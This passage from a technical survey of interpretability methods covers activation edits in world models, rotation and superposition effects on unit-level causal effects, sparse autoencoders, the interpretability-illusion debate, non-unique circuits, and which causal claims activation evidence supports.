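For the real network, Chen and Liu used the network's derivatives along the unedited trajectory to calculate where each step would send the four directions. These calculated directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the edit after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. They depend on the scene, so we could not track a fixed set of four numbers instead of the full state. An LSTM of similar size needed six directions out of 384, but Chen and Liu computed each of its edits from the correct hidden state, which they would not have in normal use.

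In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three much larger world models that generate game images: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. They let each model make four predictions, edited its activations during the fifth, and then let it run unedited for eight more steps. The edited and unedited runs used the same actions and the same random noise. The test covered 229 events in three tasks, with three random seeds for each.

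Their reference edit copies in the activations the model would have had if it had seen the real image at that moment. This requires information a predictor doesn't normally have, so it shows how much an edit at that place could achieve. They compared it with ten methods that work out the edit from training examples, including the low-rank method of Liu and Chen. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the unedited run, in percentage points. Accuracy is defined differently in each task, so rows are comparable only within a task.

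| Task | Model | Reference edit, at once | Reference edit, next eight steps | Low-rank method, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | DIAMOND | 15.23 | 10.76 | −0.01 |
| Crafter | DreamerV3 | 2.71 | 1.24 | −0.10 |
| Crafter | STORM | 8.32 | 3.62 | 0.17 |
| Cartpole | DIAMOND | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.04 |
| Cartpole | DreamerV3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Cartpole | STORM | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.03 |
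| CoinRun | DIAMOND | 7.62 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| CoinRun | DreamerV3 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| CoinRun | STORM | 6.17 | 3.35 | −0.01 |

The reference edit always improved later predictions, so the effect of a single edit can persist in a large model. In five of the nine cases, the benefit shrank as the model continued to run. In three cases, the later average was higher than the immediate gain, so a test at the moment of editing would have understated the effect.

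The low-rank method had almost no effect except on Cartpole with DreamerV3, and the other fitted methods were also weak and inconsistent. Yao and colleagues had only 15 to 36 training events per task, compared with the 1,024 pairs for the two discs, so the method may have failed because it had too little data rather than too few directions. The results therefore don't settle how many dimensions a large model needs. Training an edit on its results four steps later, instead of its immediate result, improved persistence somewhat, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole.

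To find out what carried the edit forward, they restored one part of the state at a time to its unedited value and measured how much of the gain disappeared. The edit persisted through the newest generated image in DIAMOND, through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and through both in STORM. Similarly, the corridor agent's edit could persist through its memory or its surroundings, although DIAMOND's surroundings are images it has generated itself.

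Both teams decided the actions in advance, and Liu and Chen set them all to zero. This isolates the simulator's own dynamics but leaves out the step that matters for an agent, which is choosing actions. An agent planning with an edited simulator might choose different actions, and those would change every later prediction. The experiments show that some edits change what a world model predicts over many steps. To show that an agent uses those predictions to anticipate the consequences of its actions, researchers would have to let it choose actions after the edit and check whether its choices suit the altered predictions.

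## When a component is not a good causal variable

We can measure the ACE of any single unit, but the result is hard to interpret if the network calculates with directions that combine several units. Liu and Chen, for example, changed a disc's velocity by moving a network's hidden state along four directions rather than by setting four individual units.

### Rotating the units

Suppose h1 is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, h2 is an independent fair coin with values −1 and 1, and the output is y = h1. Zeroing h1 lowers the mean output from 0.5 to 0, an effect of −0.5. Zeroing h2 has no effect.

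We now rotate the two units by 45° and undo the rotation in the next layer:

- g1 = (h1 − h2)/√2
- g2 = (h1 + h2)/√2
- y = (g1 + g2)/√2

The output is still h1 on every input. But zeroing g1 leaves y = (h1 + h2)/2, and zeroing g2 leaves y = (h1 − h2)/2. Both outputs have a mean of 0.25, so each unit now has an effect of −0.25. An experimenter would find one important unit and one useless unit in the original network, but two equally important units in the rotated one.

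The split depends on the angle of rotation. Rotating by θ gives g1 an effect of −0.5·cos²θ and g2 an effect of −0.5·sin²θ. At 30°, these are −0.375 and −0.125. Zeroing both units together has an effect of −0.5 at any angle, so the problem affects single units and not the layer as a whole.

Applying a ReLU to each unit removes this freedom. Suppose a layer's two units receive 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we rotate by 45° first, the units receive 1.41 and 0, ReLU changes nothing, and undoing the rotation gives 1 and −1. The rotated network computes something different, so the rotation is no longer just a change of coordinates. We can still reorder ReLU units, or multiply one by a positive number and divide by it later, but neither change alters the effect of zeroing a unit. Single units are therefore a natural choice in a ReLU layer. Zhou and colleagues' rotation control on AlexNet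 supports this choice, since zeroing a randomly rotated coordinate did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a filter.

The residual stream of a transformer has no natural coordinates. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream and absorb the rotation into those matrices. (LayerNorm restricts this slightly, because subtracting the mean singles out one direction.) The average causal effect of a single number in the stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. An attention head is a better choice of component because each head has its own softmax, but the coordinates of its output are arbitrary too.

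### More features than units

Even a ReLU unit may not correspond to one feature. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the internal variables that researchers intervene on, gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. This works when few features are present at once.

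Two units can store three features f1, f2 and f3 in this way:

- u1 = f1 − 0.5·f2 − 0.5·f3
- u2 = 0.87·f2 − 0.87·f3

The next layer recovers the features with three readings:

- r1 = ReLU(u1)
- r2 = ReLU(−0.5·u1 + 0.87·u2)
- r3 = ReLU(−0.5·u1 − 0.87·u2)

Here 0.87 stands for √3/2. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are 0. If f1 and f2 are both present, each has a reading of only 0.5, so the scheme works well only when features rarely occur together. The table gives the readings (r1, r2, r3) after four interventions.

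| Feature present | u1 zeroed | u2 zeroed | Direction of f2 removed | Contribution of f2 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| f2 | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| f3 | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0, 1) |

If the three features are equally common, zeroing u1 lowers the sum of the readings by 0.5 on average. That average combines the complete loss of f1 with a slight weakening of f2 and f3. Zeroing u2 lowers the sum by 0.33 on average, but this figure does not show that the network can no longer distinguish f2 from f3.

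Removing the direction of f2 from the activations deletes f2 completely, which isn't possible by removing either unit. It also weakens the other features by a quarter, because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. The intervention in the last column avoids this by using r2 to estimate how much f2 is present and subtracting only that amount. When f1 or f3 is present alone, r2 is 0, so the activations don't change.

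### Choosing other variables

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to make the intervention in the last column possible without anyone knowing the features in advance. An SAE encodes a layer's activations a as a long list of numbers c(a), usually longer than the layer itself, and a decoder d reconstructs the activations from the list. Training minimises

‖a − d(c(a))‖² + λ · Σ|c(a)|,

where the second term pushes most entries in the list towards zero. Researchers then treat each entry as a feature and intervene on it.

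Mueller and colleagues compare candidate causal variables mainly by how fine-grained they are and how hard they are to find. There are few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but one layer carries many features. Single units are finer, and we can still test every one. Sets of units could capture a feature that several units share, but n units have 2ⁿ possible sets, and adding units may also add unrelated features. Directions and multidimensional subspaces don't have to align with individual units, which suits superposition. But there are infinitely many, so researchers have to train another model to find them, and that training can introduce errors unrelated to the network.

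Researchers usually need a hypothesis or labelled data to find a subspace for a chosen variable, as in distributed alignment search. Sparse autoencoders need neither, but they are trained only to reconstruct activations, so researchers must intervene on a feature to test whether the network uses it. Even a correct direction may be too simple a variable, since some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

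Recent evidence on SAEs is less favourable than the example with three features might suggest. Joshi and colleagues cite several studies from 2025. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores for SAE features can be high even when the transformer has random weights. David Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs can merge correlated features that they are meant to separate. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features fail when the data changes. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models by changing their activations, simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

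These studies test different things, and some SAE features may still be good causal variables despite poor results in steering or classification. But the results undermine the assumption that a sparse, readable feature is automatically a better variable than a unit. Joshi and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better rather than abandon them. They cite a 2026 study by Moritz Miller and colleagues, where a penalty encouraging perpendicular features reduced interference between features during interventions. For now, an SAE feature needs the same tests as a unit, including controls with random features and measurements of damage to unrelated behaviour.

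### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A search for directions can also find one that controls the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x through three units:

- a1 = x
- a2 = 0
- a3 = x
- y = 0·a1 + 2·a2 + 1·a3

Unit a1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit a2 could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Only a3 carries the input to the output.

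The direction halfway between a1 and a2 is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value along this direction from a run on x = 5. The patch raises a1 and a2 by 2 each, which turns the activations (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched a3. The patch changes the output because a1 differs between the two inputs and a2 affects the output. Patching either unit alone would not change the output.

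Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the feedforward layer of layer 8, which the original circuit study had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then split each direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that does not. The feedforward layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. In the stream, they counted a dimension as having an effect if it reaches the three main name mover heads.

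The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
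| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the ignored part hardly changes the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the feedforward layer. Patching the whole feedforward layer slightly helps the correct name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the feedforward layer works like (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the small network. They tested the directions on sentences with new names and templates, so overfitting to particular words doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction doesn't show that training put the variable there.

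The same problem may explain why researchers can edit facts in layers where tracing finds little. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed which city the model named for a landmark, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that later weights ignore. They also found that the weight edits Kevin Meng's team developed are close to interventions along one direction. When they removed the ignored part from these interventions, every success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model gives the new fact a probability of 1. An edit can therefore open a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, as we would expect from Hase's results.

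### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these directions are real facts about the network. Natural activations vary along many dimensions that later weights ignore, and there is no reason to expect a good direction to avoid those dimensions.

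Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the small network, everyone agrees that a3 carries the signal. The outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of a3's direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part alone preserves only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify a3 as an illusion too.

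The 20% figure depends on whether we rescale the part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Its length is only 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale it, the patch preserves 100% of the effect. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 preserves 40% without rescaling and 100% with it. Neither version of the test identifies a3 as the better direction, so the criticism of the test holds for this network even though the 20% is misleading.

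Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in this network. Its three units can be rotated so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 plays the role of a3, while one of the other two rotated units is disconnected and the other is dormant. They argue that GPT-2 is different because this kind of rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a feedforward layer and the residual stream.

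The other main objection is that the effect is small. The direction in the feedforward layer changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally answers 91.6% correctly. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often share a task, and that three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer. The objection is also weaker against the experiments on facts, where the learned directions did change the model's answers.

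Both teams accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about what we can conclude from it. Someone who only wants to control the model can use the direction whether or not the pathway is normally dormant. But the result for the whole layer is strong evidence against the claim that this layer normally carries the order of the names. Patching the whole layer transfers everything it carries about the order, and the answer doesn't move towards the other name. The layer could still contain two pathways that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that most layers do, and the experiment with random weights supports them. Any study that reports a direction inside a component can check for this problem with little extra compute by patching the whole component.

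### Many explanations for one network

In the network with a1, a2 and a3, a direction (v1, v2, v3) of length 1 passes the patching test perfectly if

(v1 + v3)(2·v2 + v3) = 1.

Both a3 and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 satisfy this. So do the direction along which the activations vary, (1, 0, 1)/√2, and the direction of the outgoing weights, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Infinitely many other directions do too, so we can't use the test to determine which one holds the copy of x.

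Circuits can be just as ambiguous. Suppose four units copy a coin flip x, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are active. Any two units are enough to preserve the output on both inputs when the others are zeroed, but one unit is not. The network therefore has six smallest circuits for the same behaviour, and the result of a search that stops at the first one is arbitrary.

One network can also fit several algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the relationship between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many, a result they credit to Méloux et al. (2025). This affects both researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction, and those who find a circuit first and then interpret it.

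The choice model for the larger of two numbers agreed with the network on only six of sixteen swaps when its variable had to correspond to a fixed group of units. Suppose we instead allow any lookup table between the whole hidden layer and the model's variables. For the base (2, 1) and the source (1, 2), the choice model requires an output of 1, so the table can set the hidden layer to its activations for (1, 1). Infinitely many settings of the layer produce each output, so a large enough table can satisfy all sixteen swaps. The perfect score would be due to the table, since the network still doesn't work the way the choice model does. The warning in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* about trusting a good fit therefore matters more as the alignment becomes more flexible.

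Researchers usually guard against false alignments by restricting the alignment, for example to rotations, and testing it on inputs not used to fit it. This rules out the lookup table but not every false alignment. The directions in the feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small were a false alignment even though they were linear and worked on new sentences.

Independent evidence about how the network writes and reads a variable narrows the choice further. Makelov and colleagues calculated which change in the residual stream would most shift the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. The direction learned in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with that change, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction. They also found that the heads known to pass on the position of the repeated name write to the learned direction. A dormant pathway would be unlikely to pass both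 checks.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by asking whether two networks share an algorithm, without trying to identify it. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, and measure the closeness of two networks by how well a linear formula can convert one's activations into the other's. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be closer to the first about half the time and closer to the second the other half. If they use different algorithms, the variant should nearly always be closer to the first. The score runs from 0 for different algorithms to 1 for networks that the comparison can't tell apart.

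The test used networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six handwritten algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

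On IOI, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Some pairs didn't fit the pattern. For example, Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 Medium. The method also needs a circuit to begin with, because researchers have to know which components they can change safely. It could let them study a small model in place of a large one that shares its algorithm, but they would still have to interpret the small one.

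### Which claims the evidence supports

The network has exactly one ACE for a given unit, pair of values and distribution of inputs. Non-uniqueness becomes a problem when we call the unit "the refusal feature" or a group of heads "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues determine which descriptions the evidence allows by using Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks association lowest, then intervention, then counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

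| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations in a layer predict refusal | We can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new ways of tricking the model |
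| Counterfactual: in one run where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have made the difference in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching doesn't reach the counterfactual level. A counterfactual requires inferring the hidden factors behind one observed run, changing a variable, and recomputing the output with those factors held fixed. Their argument seems too strict for claims about raw activations in a deterministic network. The prompt determines the whole run, and the network is its own exact structural causal model, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed gives the counterfactual output. Their argument is stronger for claims about concepts such as honesty, because nobody has established which activations correspond to the concept.

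Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers describe their results, covering 186 claims in 50 papers. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher level of the ladder than the method reached. Typical cases were patching experiments described as finding "the circuit" and classifiers described as showing what a model "encodes". The share falls to 47.0% under a looser reading, which ignores gaps between wording and method that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb. A language model made the main annotations, and agreement among seven models on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). The study measures wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to argue that the underlying findings are unreliable.

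### How much uniqueness to demand

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which properties the evidence identifies, meaning those shared by every explanation that fits it. If an autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, any invertible remixing of its code, such as a rotation, can fit equally well, so reconstruction alone doesn't justify labels for the individual entries. The sparsity term in an SAE narrows the set of possible codes but doesn't guarantee a unique one.

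More varied data can help. Sparse shift autoencoders, introduced by Joshi and colleagues in 2025, learn from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a more pragmatic standard, which is to choose test tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to a practical goal, and to judge methods by their results on those tasks. By this standard, researchers have succeeded in using a model's internal concepts to improve the play of chess grandmasters, and in making language models refuse requests by adding a single direction to the activations. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test may not carry over to new conditions.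 For example, edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers trained on activations can fail on new data. They argue that identifiability would show researchers in advance which assumption to check.

Requiring a proof of identifiability is too strict as a general rule. Such a proof relies on assumptions about the data that may fail in new conditions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a uniquely recovered feature might play no part in the network's computation, so researchers would still have to intervene on it to find out. They also leave it to future work to show that their framework can predict failures. Someone who wants to monitor a model for one kind of request can learn more from testing the monitor on realistic new data than from a proof about its features.

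The demand is more reasonable when a use depends on separating one variable from others, and Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest different standards for different tasks. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is enough to know the activations up to a linear remixing. Steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variable. For example, a linear classifier can recover h1 perfectly from the rotated units g1 and g2, because h1 = (g1 + g2)/√2, and zeroing both units removes h1 completely. But removing h1 while leaving h2 intact requires knowing the rotation, because zeroing either unit alone damages both h1 and h2.
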